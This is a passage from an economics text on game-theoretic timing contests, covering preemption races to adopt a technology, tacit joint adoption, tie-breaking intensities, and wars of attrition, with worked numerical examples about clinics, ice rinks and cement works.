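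Hoppe reports that Michael Riordan, using the Fudenberg and Tirole model in a 1992 paper, found that regulating prices and entry may slow adoption by making preemption less attractive. In Example A, a price cap that cut the lone adopter's income from 10 to 8 would delay the first purchase from year 9.2 to year 12.0. The clinics would lose nothing, since each would still earn 2, but patients would wait almost three years longer for the first scanner.

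An analyst can also run the calculation in reverse and infer profits from purchase dates, as Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler point out. Suppose the analyst knows the price path and the discount rate of 20 per cent, and sees one clinic buy at 80 and the other at 20. The second purchase implies that a scanner adds 20 per cent of 20, or 4 a year, to the second clinic's profit. The two prices together imply that a lone adopter earns 10 a year more than its rival. The inference relies on the assumption that the clinics were racing.

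### Late joint adoption

The proof that the first purchase comes at T1 relied on both clinics buying at once from T2 onwards if neither had bought yet. That holds in Example A because M, the payoff from buying together, peaks at T2 and then falls. If firms already earn profits that a rival's adoption would destroy, M can keep rising long after T2, as it did for the two printing firms.

In Example B, the price of the technology and the discount rate are the same as in Example A. Each firm earns 3 a year before anyone adopts. A lone adopter earns 7.5, its rival earns 0, and each earns 4 once both have adopted. The follower's best date is again year 23.0, when the price is 20. Before that date the payoffs are:

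L(t) = 26.5 + 45x − 200x²

F(t) = 32 − 30x

M(t) = 30 + 10x − 200x²

From year 23.0 onwards all three equal M.

| Year of first purchase | Price | L | F | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9 | 55.0 | 23.75 | 23.75 | 17.63 |
| 18 | 33.1 | 28.47 | 27.04 | 26.19 |
| 21.9 | 22.5 | 29.03 | 28.63 | 28.59 |
| 23.0 | 20.0 | 29.00 | 29.00 | 29.00 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 |
| 36.9 | 5.0 | 30.13 | 30.13 | 30.13 |
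| 50 | 1.3 | 30.06 | 30.06 | 30.06 |

The race works as before, so the two prices must add up to 7.5/0.1 = 75. The leader therefore pays 55 in year 12.9, and each firm earns 23.75. Without the technology, each firm would have earned 3 a year forever, which is worth 30, so the race leaves both firms worse off.

The firms can do better by waiting together. Suppose both plan to buy in year 36.9. A firm that breaks the plan and buys in year 30 gets 30.00 instead of 30.13, because the price is already so low that its rival buys the same day. A firm that buys before year 23.0 gets some time alone, but it can earn at most 29.03, by buying in year 21.9. Neither firm gains by moving early, so the plan is an equilibrium.

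The same reasoning supports joint adoption at any date from year 23.1 to year 36.9. Before year 23.1, joint adoption is worth less than 29.03, so a firm would do better to lead in year 21.9. After year 36.9, M is falling, so either firm would prefer to adopt in year 36.9, prompting its rival to adopt too.

Smirnov and Wait give a rule that covers both the race and joint adoption. When the curves are continuous, the first move can come at a date when L equals F and L is at least as high as at any earlier date. In Example B, the first move can therefore come at year 12.9 or at any date from year 23.1 to 36.9. In Example A, it can come only at year 9.2, because L has fallen from 6.5 to 2 by the time the curves meet again.

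Late joint adoption is therefore possible when the peak of M is at least as high as the peak of L before T2. The condition becomes simpler when the price falls at the discount rate:

π₁(1) − π₁(2) ≤ 2 × (π₀(0) − π₀(1))

The left side is what the lone adopter loses when its rival also adopts, and the right side is twice what a firm loses when its rival adopts first. To derive the condition, let g₁ be the first adopter's gain, g₂ the second adopter's gain, and g the gain to each firm when both adopt together, which is π₁(2) − π₀(0). If g is positive, comparing the two peaks gives g² ≥ g₁² − 2(g₁ − g)g₂, which reduces to g₁ + g ≤ 2g₂, or equivalently g₁ − g ≤ 2(g₂ − g). In Example B the two sides are 3.5 and 6, so the condition holds. In Example A they are 6 and 0, so it fails.

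Firms find it easier to wait when a laggard loses more, because a laggard that is losing money adopts quickly. The leader then has too little time alone to justify paying a high price to be first.

The condition is not hard to meet. In the Cournot duopoly with linear demand, the standard model of two firms that choose quantities, it holds whenever the cut in unit cost, d, is at most 40 per cent of S, the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the current unit cost. When S is 12 and d is 3, the two sides of the condition are 11 and 14, so it holds. Someone who computes only T1 for a modest cost-saving innovation may miss an equilibrium in which neither firm adopts for years.

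If the firms would earn no more after both adopt than they earn now, M never peaks, and the joint plan is never to adopt. *Characterizing Coordination in Investment Timing* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2011) covers both this case and delayed joint investment, in markets where demand grows at random. In its advertising example, negative campaigns may shrink the market, so both firms do best if neither runs one, while campaigns that make people like the product may enlarge it.

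Late joint adoption cannot occur if firms fix their dates in advance. If its rival is committed to buying in year 36.9, a firm in Example B should buy in year 21.9 and be the only adopter for fifteen years, for a payoff of 31.66. The firms keep to the joint plan because each would see the other's purchase and match it at once. The ability to respond therefore costs the clinics half their profit but lets the firms in Example B avoid a race.

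### Choosing between the equilibria

Fudenberg and Tirole argue that when one equilibrium is better for every firm than all the others, it is the natural one to expect. Both firms in Example B prefer buying together in year 36.9 to every other equilibrium, and each knows that the other does too, so each can expect the other to wait even if they never discuss it. Smirnov and Wait use the same idea and give conditions under which equilibria can be ranked in this way.

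Steg's *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* shows that when M never exceeds L or F, players who earn equal payoffs in equilibrium can each earn at most the highest value reached by the lower of L and F. In Example B this limit is 30.13, which joint adoption in year 36.9 achieves. In Example A it is 2, so no agreement that treats the clinics alike can improve on the outcome of the race.

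Steg also shows that a race becomes inevitable when L at some date is higher than anything the firms could get by continuing to wait. In Example B, if the lone adopter earned 11 a year instead of 7.5, L would peak at 31.0 in year 16.1, and a firm would rather lead then than wait for a payoff of 30.13. Each firm knows this, so the joint plan collapses and the race brings the first purchase forward to year 8.0, where each firm earns 18.5. The switch happens when the lone adopter's profit passes 10, so a slightly more profitable innovation can cut both firms' payoffs by a third.

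There are good reasons to doubt that firms will always reach the best equilibrium, and the most serious is that it depends on a rival responding instantly. Suppose that the firms in Example B can buy only on the first of each month and plan to buy together in year 36.9. A firm that buys one month early earns at a rate of 7.5 a year for that month instead of 3, and forgoes a saving on the price of about 1 a year, so it gains roughly 300 dollars. The same incentive exists in every earlier month in which the price is no higher than 22.5, so the firms cannot sustain the plan and again race to be first. Steg proves that when firms can move only at separate dates, however close together, there is a unique symmetric equilibrium, and that it approaches the preemption outcome as the gaps shrink.

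That result does not quite rule out late joint adoption. Steg notes that the joint dates reappear if firms ignore very small gains, and the gains they need to ignore shrink towards zero as the gaps between dates do. A firm might well pass up 300 dollars to avoid starting a price war, but it is less likely to pass up the several thousand it would gain if its rival needed a year or more to install the technology. Late joint adoption is therefore most plausible where rivals can see and match a purchase quickly.

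Mistrust is a further problem, though less so at the start of the race. A firm that waits in year 12.9 and sees its rival buy gets 23.75, the same as it would have got by leading, so it loses nothing by trying the joint plan. Waiting is riskier later. In year 19 leading pays 28.76, while a firm that waits and is overtaken at once gets 27.51. A firm that expects to get 30.13 if it is not overtaken should buy immediately if it thinks the chance of being overtaken is more than about 52 per cent. A firm that expects its rival to abandon the plan and buy in year 19 also has reason to buy just before then.

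Steg found a set of equilibria between the race and full cooperation that Fudenberg and Tirole had left out of their classification. The firms plan to adopt together at a late date, but from some earlier date each adopts at a low hazard rate that leaves the other indifferent between leading and waiting. If this starts in year 18 of Example B, each firm's hazard rate is initially about 0.24 a year and its expected payoff is 28.47, the value of L at that date. The later the start, the higher the payoff. Together with the joint-adoption dates, these equilibria cover every payoff from 23.75 to 30.13, so the theory alone doesn't determine what the firms will earn.

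Billette de Villemeur and colleagues describe the choice between a race and joint investment as a coordination problem, and call the joint outcome tacit collusion. In their application to firms that compete by choosing capacity, tacit collusion is more likely when the firms already have large capacities and each new investment is large. These features can help a solver judge which equilibrium is more plausible in a particular market.

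Purchase dates and prices also distinguish the two kinds of equilibrium. In Example B, the race leads to a first purchase in year 12.9 at a price of 55 and a second ten years later at 20. Under joint adoption, there are no purchases until at least year 23.1, when two occur at once at a price below 20. If year 15 passes without a purchase, the firms are not in the race that T1 describes.

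## Writing strategies that make the preemption date an equilibrium

The race to T1 (year 9.2) in Example A works only if each clinic plans to buy at once when the other hesitates. Such plans are hard to write down because both clinics might buy at the same time. If both buy at T1, each pays 80 for an income of only 4 a year and ends up with −16, when it could have got 2 by letting the other go first.

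### Why ordinary plans fail

Suppose each clinic's plan is a purchase date. If both choose T1, each gets −16 and would rather wait. If one chooses T1 and the other chooses a date a month later, the first clinic can delay its purchase by almost a month, still lead, and gain nearly 200 dollars. To hold the first clinic to T1, its rival would have to buy immediately afterwards. But continuous time has no next instant, so any later date the rival chooses leaves the first clinic time to wait.

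Letting clinics randomise their purchase dates does no better, because the hazard rate that keeps a clinic indifferent between buying and waiting is infinite at T1. The rate is about 52 a year one week after T1 and about 365 a year one day after.

Suppose a clinic starts randomising at these rates shortly after T1. The chance that it still has no scanner in year 10 is 11 per cent if it starts a month after T1, 3 per cent if a week after, and 0.4 per cent if a day after. If it starts at T1 itself, the chance that it still has no scanner is zero at every later date. The clinic is therefore certain to buy at T1, and so is its rival, which brings back the tie at −16. Steg proves that the same thing happens throughout Fudenberg and Tirole's model.

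### Grab the dollar

Fudenberg and Tirole explained their remedy with a toy game. A dollar lies between two players, and in each round each can grab it. A lone grabber gains 1 and the other player gets nothing. If both grab, each loses 1. If neither does, they play another round.

In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player grabs with probability one half in every round. A player who never grabs gets zero, so a player who is willing to wait in every round must also have an expected payoff of zero from grabbing. If the rival grabs with probability p, the expected payoff from grabbing is (1 − p) − p, which is zero when p is one half.

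Each round then has four equally likely results: only A grabs, only B grabs, both grab, or neither does. If neither grabs, they play another round, so the game ends in each of the other three ways with probability one third. The chance that the dollar is still there after ten rounds is about one in a million, so the game is almost certainly over within ten days if each round lasts a day, and within ten seconds if each lasts a second. However short the rounds are, the three endings remain equally likely and each player's expected payoff is zero.

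A probability distribution over dates cannot describe this limit. As the rounds shrink, the probability that each player's plan has them grab by any given date after the start approaches 1, so the limiting distribution puts all its weight on date 0. Laraki and colleagues point out that if both players follow that plan, both grab at date 0 and each loses 1, although their expected payoff in the games with short rounds was zero. Rapsch (2025) explains in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* that no other symmetric plan works. If one player may still be waiting at some later date, the other does better by making sure to grab before then, at a random moment so that a tie is unlikely.

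Fudenberg and Tirole therefore added a second part to each strategy. A player chooses a distribution over dates and, for each date, an intensity. The intensity is the player's probability of moving in each of an unlimited series of rounds that all take place at that date. It matters only at dates when the player is certain to move if nobody has moved yet. The two players' intensities then determine how likely each is to move first and how likely both are to move at once.

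### The intensity formula

In a race, a lone mover gets L, its rival gets F, and both get M if they move together. Let a be the intensity, the same for both firms. A firm that waits through all the rounds ends up as the follower, because its rival is bound to move in one of them. Moving must therefore also be worth F:

(1 − a)L + aM = F, which gives a = (L − F) / (L − M)

In any round, at least one firm moves with probability 2a − a², and both move with probability a². The rounds therefore end in a joint move with probability a / (2 − a), and with a given firm moving alone with probability (1 − a) / (2 − a). The intensity a is higher when leading is worth more and lower when a tie costs more.

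In Example A the formula simplifies to a = (0.4 − x) / 0.3, where x is the value today of a dollar received at date t. The table gives the results for selected years.

| Year | L | M | Intensity | Each clinic's chance of buying alone | Chance that both buy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 (T1) | 2.0 | −16.0 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.7 | −12.4 | 0.11 | 47% | 6% | 2.0 |
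| 12 | 6.0 | −6.1 | 0.33 | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |
| 13.9 | 6.5 | −2.5 | 0.50 | 33% | 33% | 2.0 |
| 18 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.78 | 18% | 64% | 2.0 |
| 23.0 (T2) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 2.0 |

At year 13.9, the clinics play the dollar game with larger stakes. A clinic that leads gets 4.5 more than a follower, and a clinic that ties gets 4.5 less than a follower. The intensity is therefore one half, and the expected payoff is (6.5 + 2 − 2.5) / 3 = 2.

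At T1 the intensity is zero. Taken literally, this would mean that neither clinic ever buys, so Fudenberg and Tirole use the limit of the outcomes just after T1, when the intensity is small but positive. Thijssen (2012, *Equilibria in Continuous Time Preemption Games with Spectrally-Negative Markovian Payoffs*) explains why ties vanish in that limit. If each player moves with a tiny probability ε per round, the chance of a tie in a round is ε², which is far smaller than the chance that only one player moves. With an intensity of 0.01, for example, both clinics buy in about 1 case in 200. In the limit, at T1, each clinic leads with probability one half and they never buy together.

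Each clinic's complete plan is to wait until T1, use the intensities in the table between T1 and T2, and buy at once from T2 onwards. If a clinic delays at all at T1, its rival buys first and the clinic gets 2. Buying before T1 gives less than 2. Neither clinic can gain by changing its plan, and this is still true if the game reaches year 13.9 without a purchase. The clinics do not expect to reach that year, but their plans for it and for other years after T1 make delay unprofitable.

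### When both firms move by mistake

Fudenberg and Tirole call it a coordination failure when both firms move but only one should. This never happens in a race that starts before T1, but it can if the race starts later. Suppose a regulator does not approve the scanner until year 13.9. Both clinics then immediately try to buy, and with probability one third both succeed, at a price of 50 each. Rents are equal only on average, because one clinic may end up with 6.5 and the other with 2, or both with −2.5.

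The same applies to a race with no T1, such as a race for a scanner that costs 60 at date 0. Tsay warned in a comment on Fudenberg and Tirole that an equilibrium may not exist, but the intensity formula still gives an answer here. At date 0, L is 20, F is 6.7 and M is −20, so the intensity is one third. One clinic leads with probability 80 per cent and both buy with probability 20 per cent. The expected payoff is 6.7, the same as a follower's, but when only one clinic leads, it earns three times as much as its rival.

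Two purchases on the same day could be a collision or the late joint adoption that is possible in Example B. The price helps to distinguish them, because in a collision both firms buy at a price where only one should have bought.

### What happens when firms move at separate dates

Fudenberg and Tirole presented their intensities as the limit of games with very short rounds, but worked out that limit only for a simple example like the dollar game. Steg considered this a gap, because equilibria of games played in rounds can depend heavily on what happens in the last round, and supplied the missing proof in 2016.

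In Steg's version, firms can adopt only on a fixed list of dates, which need not be evenly spaced. Let V be what a firm expects to earn if neither firm adopts on the present date. A firm is indifferent between adopting and waiting when its rival adopts with probability

(L − V) / (L − V + F − M)

Adopting is best once the technology is cheap enough that even a follower would buy immediately. This determines the continuation value V at the date before, and a solver can then work backwards one date at a time to find the only symmetric equilibrium.

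Steg then lets the gaps between dates shrink. While a tie is worth less than following, V never falls from one date to the next. If V stayed between F and L without approaching either, it would rise by a noticeable amount at every date, and with enough dates it would exceed anything the firms could earn at T2. V must therefore approach F, so the probability above approaches (L − F) / (L − M). The date of the first adoption approaches T1, and each firm is equally likely to lead.

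The approach can be slow. In Example A, V is almost exactly 2 on every list of dates, so the probabilities in the table apply almost unchanged. These probabilities are so low just after T1 that the clinics may pass many dates before either buys.

| Clinics can buy | Date by which a purchase is as likely as not | Chance that both buy together |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Year 11 | 17% |
| Once a month | About eight months after T1 | 5% |
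| Once a day | About six weeks after T1 | Under 1% |
| At any instant | T1 | 0% |

The clinics must be able to act about four times as often to halve the delay after T1. Each still expects 2 despite the delay, because the risk of a tie offsets what they save by buying later. In a market where firms commit money once a year, such as through an annual budget, T1 is therefore the earliest likely date for the first purchase, and an occasional double purchase is consistent with a race.

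Separate dates also allow asymmetric equilibria. The firms can take turns, with one certain to adopt on odd dates and the other on even dates. Each firm adopts on its turn because it would otherwise become the follower at the next date, and its rival waits to avoid a tie. In Example A the first purchase still comes just after T1 and both clinics still earn about 2, so the main prediction holds. But if the race starts in year 13.9, the clinic whose turn it is gets 6.5 and the other gets 2. Steg notes that these outcomes need not converge as the gaps between dates shrink, because they depend on where the dates fall and which firm goes first.

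The additional equilibria that Steg found in continuous time, in which firms randomise before a late joint adoption, need no intensities before the joint date. The firms start randomising after T1, when L is already above F, so the hazard rates are finite. In Example B, if they start in year 18, the chance that neither adopts before the joint date in year 23.1 is about 37 per cent. The firms stop randomising when L peaks, and they are willing to wait beyond that point only if joint adoption pays at least as much as leading would have paid at the peak. It pays less than that in Example A, so no similar equilibrium exists there.

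### Tossing a coin instead

Many models avoid intensities by adding a rule for ties. Under the simplest rule, a coin toss decides which firm leads when both try to move at the same instant, and the other follows. This suits models in which each firm names a definite date. Simon and Stinchcombe, for example, developed a theory for strategies without randomisation that treats continuous time as an infinitely fine grid.

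With a coin toss, both clinics can plan to buy at T1. Leading and following are both worth 2, so neither clinic minds losing the toss, and neither gains by waiting. The date and the payoffs are the same as before, and the mathematics is much easier. But in year 13.9 a clinic that joins the toss expects (6.5 + 2) / 2 = 4.25, more than twice what it expects with intensities, and the clinics never buy together.

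Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, object that breaking ties by coin toss is ad hoc, because the risk of moving together is one of the main features of these contests. A firm that knows a coin toss will prevent a tie has no reason to hold back. The objection matters most when the race starts late, or when payoffs jump at random into the range where leading is better. When payoffs change smoothly and the race starts before T1, the coin toss has no observable effect.

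Whether a coin toss is realistic depends on how firms buy. If a manufacturer handles one order at a time and tells the second customer about the first order in time to cancel, something like a coin toss takes place. If two clinics sign contracts with different suppliers on the same afternoon, both purchases can go through.

Thijssen compares several such rules in one framework. If a tie always yields M, two identical firms have no equilibrium with a first move before T2, at least when each firm's plan depends only on the current state of the market. In Example A, if both clinics are due to buy in year 12, either would rather hold off. If only one is due to buy, it would rather wait until year 13.9, but its rival would then buy just before that. If a tie is worth F on average, as the intensities ensure, the race to T1 is an equilibrium again.

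Thijssen concludes that the outcome depends on whether the firms have time to sort out who goes first. In the model, the market changes in continuous time, while the firms play the dollar game in a series of rounds that take up none of that time. Where events move too fast for such rounds, Thijssen expects less preemption, because no firm will risk moving at the same time as another.

Tie rules matter less when players draw their dates from smooth distributions. In Stańczak and Struski's game between two shops, a random draw also gives one shop priority if both pick the same date, but the game has no equilibrium in which each shop picks a definite date, so the rule hardly ever applies.

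### Accepting small errors, or slower news

Laraki and colleagues keep ordinary strategies and relax the definition of equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. They prove that every two-player timing game with discounting and continuous, bounded payoffs has a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for any ε > 0.

In such an equilibrium, the two clinics can take daily turns from T1 onwards, starting with clinic A. The clinic whose turn it is buys at once, and the other plans to buy at the start of its own turn. The first clinic could gain by waiting until the end of its day, but by less than seven dollars. Its rival cannot buy first, because the clinic whose turn it is buys immediately.

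The drawback is that the two clinics must behave differently although they are identical. Laraki and colleagues show that the dollar game has no symmetric ε-equilibrium when ε is small, so someone has to decide which clinic takes the first shift. However, an ε-equilibrium in continuous time remains an approximate equilibrium when firms can move only at separate dates that are close together, so the idealised model applies directly to practical cases.

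Another approach changes what firms can see. The difficulty at T1 arises because a clinic's payoff jumps when it buys at the same instant as its rival instead of a moment earlier or later. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each detect the other's move after a random delay. Payoffs then change smoothly with the chosen dates, which lets Fudenberg and Koh prove that an equilibrium exists. This approach is sensible when rivals can hide their moves for a while, but it departs from the benchmark, in which a follower reacts at once.

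### Are intensities proper strategies?

In game theory, a strategy is normally a complete plan that a player can choose alone, and the players' strategies together should determine the outcome. In continuous time, they may not. Suppose two players can each switch from one action to another, and each plans to switch as soon as either has switched. Rapsch uses an example of this kind to show that such strategies are consistent with infinitely many outcomes, since both players could switch right after any date. Laraki and colleagues point out that timing games avoid this problem when a strategy is just a date. For games in which players move repeatedly, *A Note on the Definition of Strategies in Opportunity Hunting Games* (2025) proves that a pair of strategies leads to a single probability distribution over outcomes, using an induction that can continue past infinitely many moves.

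Riedel and Steg extend the definition of intensities to unequal firms and random payoffs by dropping a continuity requirement that Fudenberg and Tirole imposed. They require that each firm be able to choose any strategy regardless of its rival's choice, and they criticise an earlier adaptation by Thijssen and co-authors for restricting the two firms' strategies jointly.

Rapsch finds problems in both Fudenberg and Tirole's version and Riedel and Steg's. Players choose a separate plan for each possible starting date, and these plans must then agree. Payoffs come directly from the strategies, without any record of who moved when. Once the rounds at a given date have begun, a player cannot revise its plan between rounds.

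Rapsch's alternative adds an ordered series of moments to each instant, so that one player can move and the other can respond at the same calendar time. Players use private random numbers to decide whether to move at each of these moments, and they can revise their plans in between. As before, the dollar game ends with only A moving, only B moving or both moving, each with probability one third.

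The dollar can also be worth more to one player than to the other. If it is worth 3 to B, who still loses only 1 in a tie, then A must grab with probability three quarters to keep B indifferent, while B still grabs with probability one half. Once somebody grabs, A has a three-sevenths chance of getting the dollar alone and B has a one-seventh chance, so the player who values the dollar more is less likely to get it.

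Rapsch's equilibrium holds only after histories that do not depend on the rival's private random numbers, because a player cannot draw a new, independent number at every instant of continuous time without breaking the model's mathematics. Rapsch leaves other histories to future research.

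## Solving the contest to be last: the war of attrition

A firm in a war of attrition wants to be second, so it holds out too long, whereas a firm in a race moves too early because it fears being second. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* gives three conditions for the contest: F is above L, F is above M, and L is falling. A player that expects its rival to move soon will therefore wait, while a player that is going to move first should do so straight away.

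In Example C, two ice rinks share a town that has enough skaters for one. While both stay open, each loses 1 a year (in hundreds of thousands of dollars, ignoring interest). When one closes, it gets nothing more, and the other has a business worth 10. If the first closure comes after t years, L is −t, F is 10 − t and M is −t, so all three conditions hold from the start.

### The two kinds of equilibrium

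In the simplest equilibrium, as with the ferry companies, one rink closes at once and gets 0, while the other plans never to close and gets 10. If the first rink were still open in year 3, it would still do best to close and its rival would still do best to stay, so the equilibrium is subgame-perfect. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, points out that it is also efficient, since neither side spends anything on the fight. But the rinks are identical, so there is an equally good equilibrium in which they swap roles.

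In the other kind of equilibrium, both rinks randomise their closing times. By the indifference formula, each closes at a rate of 0.1 a year, the yearly loss of 1 divided by the prize of 10. Interest would not change this rate, because it discounts the year's loss and the prize by the same factor.

Each rink closes at a rate of 0.1 a year, so the contest ends at a rate of 0.2 a year and lasts 5 years on average. Half of all contests end within three and a half years, but about one in seven lasts more than ten years, and then even the survivor has lost more than its prize is worth. A rink that has already lost 9 has no more reason to close than it had on the first day, because it can't recover that money and another year still costs 1 for roughly a one-in-ten chance of winning 10.

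Each rink loses 5 on average and has an even chance of winning 10, so its expected payoff is 0. Closing on the first day would also give it 0. The two payoffs must be equal because the first day is one of the closing dates between which the rink is indifferent.

There are also equilibria in between. Suppose A closes on the first day with probability 30 per cent, and if it does not, each rink then closes at a rate of 0.1 a year. B then expects a payoff of 3 and A expects 0. Any other probability also works, so there are infinitely many equilibria. But the rinks cannot both have a chance of closing on the first day, because each would do better to wait a moment and see whether the other had closed.

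A rink also cannot plan to close for certain at some later date. Suppose both rinks know that A will run out of money in year 8. B can win 10 by waiting at most eight years, so it will not close first, and A should close now. If A's money would last until year 15 instead, B would be sure to stay from year 5 onwards, so A would have to close by year 5. B would then have to wait at most five years, so it would stay from the first day, and A should again close now.

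### Maynard Smith's contest

Maynard Smith found the mixed equilibrium first, for animals. If winning is worth v and each unit of time costs 1, the length of time for which an animal persists has the density

p(t) = (1/v) × exp(−t/v)

This is the same as a constant hazard rate of 1/v, or 0.1 when v is 10. A mutant that always persists for a fixed time m gets 0 against the random strategy, the same as the random strategy gets against itself. But the random strategy earns more against the mutant than the mutant earns against its own kind, by 2v × exp(−m/v) − 3v/2 + m. This difference is always at least about 0.19v, so natural selection removes the mutant.

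Maynard Smith explains that v measures the winner's advantage over the loser. The loser can look for another meal, so v is the energy that search would take, not the energy in the food. An expected payoff of zero therefore doesn't imply that the animals starve, as they would if they spent as much energy fighting over food as it contained. Similarly, the rinks' prize is the value of the surviving business minus whatever the owner could get by selling the building and doing something else.

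An animal gains nothing by showing how long it plans to persist, because a rival that learns it will quit early will outwait it. Maynard Smith therefore expected animals to display at constant intensity until they give up, and cited a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish in which the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end.

Two animals can settle a contest without a fight if one always arrives first and both can tell which. If the first arrival is prepared to persist for longer than v and the later one leaves at once, each animal gets v/2 on average, and a mutant that ignores the order of arrival does worse. The opposite rule, under which the first arrival leaves, is just as stable. Firms could also settle a contest this way, for example if both expected the older rink to stay, even if age did not affect how long a rink could hold out.

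### The race and the waiting contest compared

The clinics in Example A each earned 2, the follower's payoff, and the rinks each expect 0, the leader's payoff. In both cases a player can always settle for the less attractive role, since a clinic can let its rival buy first and a rink can close today. Players compete for the better role until that role is worth no more than this fallback.

The two clinics earn the same payoff whichever of them leads, but the rinks' payoffs are equal only in expectation. The surviving rink always ends up 10 ahead of the one that closed, making 5 on average while the other loses 5. Equal results for two rivals are therefore evidence of a race, since a waiting contest should produce unequal results even between identical firms.

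In Example A, every equilibrium gives the clinics 2 each. In Example C, the rinks get 0 each only if both randomise from the start. If one closes at once, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. In every equilibrium of Example C, at least one rink has an expected payoff of 0, a result that *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) states for the classic game.

The clinics kept almost half of what they could have earned by fixing their dates, but when the rinks randomise, they lose 10 between them on average, which is the whole value of the surviving business. A bigger prize does not raise their expected payoff, because the contest lasts longer. If the prize were 20, each rink would close at a rate of 0.05 a year, the contest would last ten years on average, and both would still expect 0.

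### When one rink has more to gain

Now suppose surviving is worth only 5 to A but still 10 to B. A needs a greater chance of winning to offset its loss of 1 a year, so B must close at a rate of 0.2 a year. B needs the same chance as before, so A still closes at a rate of 0.1. B therefore leaves at twice A's rate and survives only a third of the time, even though it has more to win.

Raising B's prize further makes the result even stranger. The table shows the equilibrium in which neither rink has a chance of closing on the first day. Both have an expected payoff of 0 in every row.

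| A's prize | B's prize | A's closing rate | B's closing rate | Average length | Chance that B survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 years | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.3 years | 33% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4.0 years | 20% |
| 5 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 4.4 years | 11% |

Each rink's closing rate depends only on its rival's prize and losses. When B's prize rises, B's own rate stays the same, because in equilibrium that rate must keep A indifferent between staying and closing, and A's prize and losses have not changed. A's rate has to fall, or B would strictly prefer to stay. Only the ratio of prize to losses matters, as Levin notes, so doubling both for one firm leaves both closing rates unchanged.

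Neither rink can gain by changing its plan, but critics doubt that anyone would play this way. B is indifferent among all rates, so it has no reason of its own to choose exactly 0.2. Levin calls the result "strange" and suggests that A, with less to win, would more realistically close at once. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls it "quirky". Gieczewski finds it implausible and thinks that mixed equilibria make sense only when the players are alike. Economists have therefore looked for features of real contests that would leave only one equilibrium.

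### Contests with an end in sight

In *Exit*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) studied firms of different sizes in a shrinking market. When the firms have the same unit costs, the largest leaves first in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Suppose two cement works each have a cost of 10 per unit and must either run at full capacity or close. The large one makes 3 units a year and the small one makes 2. The price in year t is 20 − t minus the total output, so it falls every year. Together the two works start to lose money in year 5. The large works could stay profitable alone until year 7, and the small one until year 8, because its smaller output depresses the price less. Ignoring interest, we can work backwards:

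1. The large works will close by year 7 whatever its rival does.

2. If the small works is then alone from year 7 to year 8, it earns 1. From about year 6.7, its remaining losses before year 7 are less than that, so it is sure to stay.

3. The large works therefore cannot win after year 6.7 and would close by then. This lengthens the small works' time alone and raises its value to 1.6, so the small works is sure to stay from about year 6.2.

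4. The large works would now close by year 6.2. From then on, being alone is worth 3.3 to the small works, while waiting from year 5 until year 6.2 costs it only 1.4. It will therefore stay from the start, and the large works closes in year 5, as soon as the losses begin.

The small works could survive alone for a year longer than the large one, which is enough to settle the contest without a fight. The large works would outlast the small one only if its unit cost were more than 10 per cent lower. Ghemawat and Nalebuff's own examples also suggest that a large firm may need a surprisingly big cost advantage. In *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990), firms can cut capacity gradually, and large firms shrink first until they are the size of their smaller rivals.

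A fixed end date can have the same effect. Suppose the town in Example C will demolish any rinks still open in year 12 to build a road, and will pay each owner 4 if both are open. If both rinks stay to the end, each gets −8 in total, the same as if it had closed in year 8. So each rink can close at a random time, at a rate of 0.1 a year, until year 8. If both are still open then, they wait for the compensation.

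If the town offers 4 to A and 5 to B, this equilibrium disappears. B is now sure to stay from year 7, while A would lose another 5 waiting for a payment of 4, so A would close by year 7. Since B can win 10 by waiting at most seven years, it never closes first, and A should close today. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* gives the general rule for contests in which following stays better than leading up to a fixed end date. Both players can randomise only if the payoff from leading falls to the value of waiting until the end at the same date for both. Unequal firms will rarely meet this condition, but it is easier to justify in biology, where the contestants are often members of one population.

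### Rivals that may never leave

Firms often do not know how much their rivals are losing. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, let each firm know its own cost but not the other's. A firm that is still in the market after several years probably has low costs, so each firm grows more pessimistic about its rival as time passes.

Levin's notes contain a similar model in which the prize is private. Suppose each rink's prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and only its owner knows the figure. In the symmetric equilibrium, an owner with a higher prize stays longer. At the moment an owner closes, the cost of staying slightly longer just equals the prize multiplied by the chance that the rival closes in that time. This gives a closing date of

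T(v) = −v − 20 × ln(1 − v/20)

An owner with a prize of 5 closes after about nine months, one with 10 after 3.9 years, and one with 15 after 12.7 years. No owner randomises, but an outsider who cannot see the prizes cannot predict when rinks will close. An owner with a prize of 10 expects to gain 2.5, so private information lets the rinks keep some of the rent they lost in Example C.

Private information alone does not rule out an equilibrium in which A closes at once and B never does. Fudenberg and Tirole rule it out by assuming that each firm has some chance of having costs so low that it will never close. If A is still open after the first day, B must then conclude that A is such a firm, and B should close. Knowing this, an ordinary A would rather wait a moment than close. The model has a unique equilibrium, which makes it useful for empirical work, and Takahashi's *Estimating a War of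 Attrition* (2013) adapts it to American cinemas.

We can see how this assumption favours the stronger firm in another of Levin's models, where the prizes are known but each rink has a small chance of never closing. Let the prizes be 5 for A and 10 for B, and the chance 1 per cent for each. After the first day, ordinary owners of A and B must close at the same rates as before, 0.1 and 0.2. At those rates, only owners who never close would be left after 46 years for A and 23 years for B.

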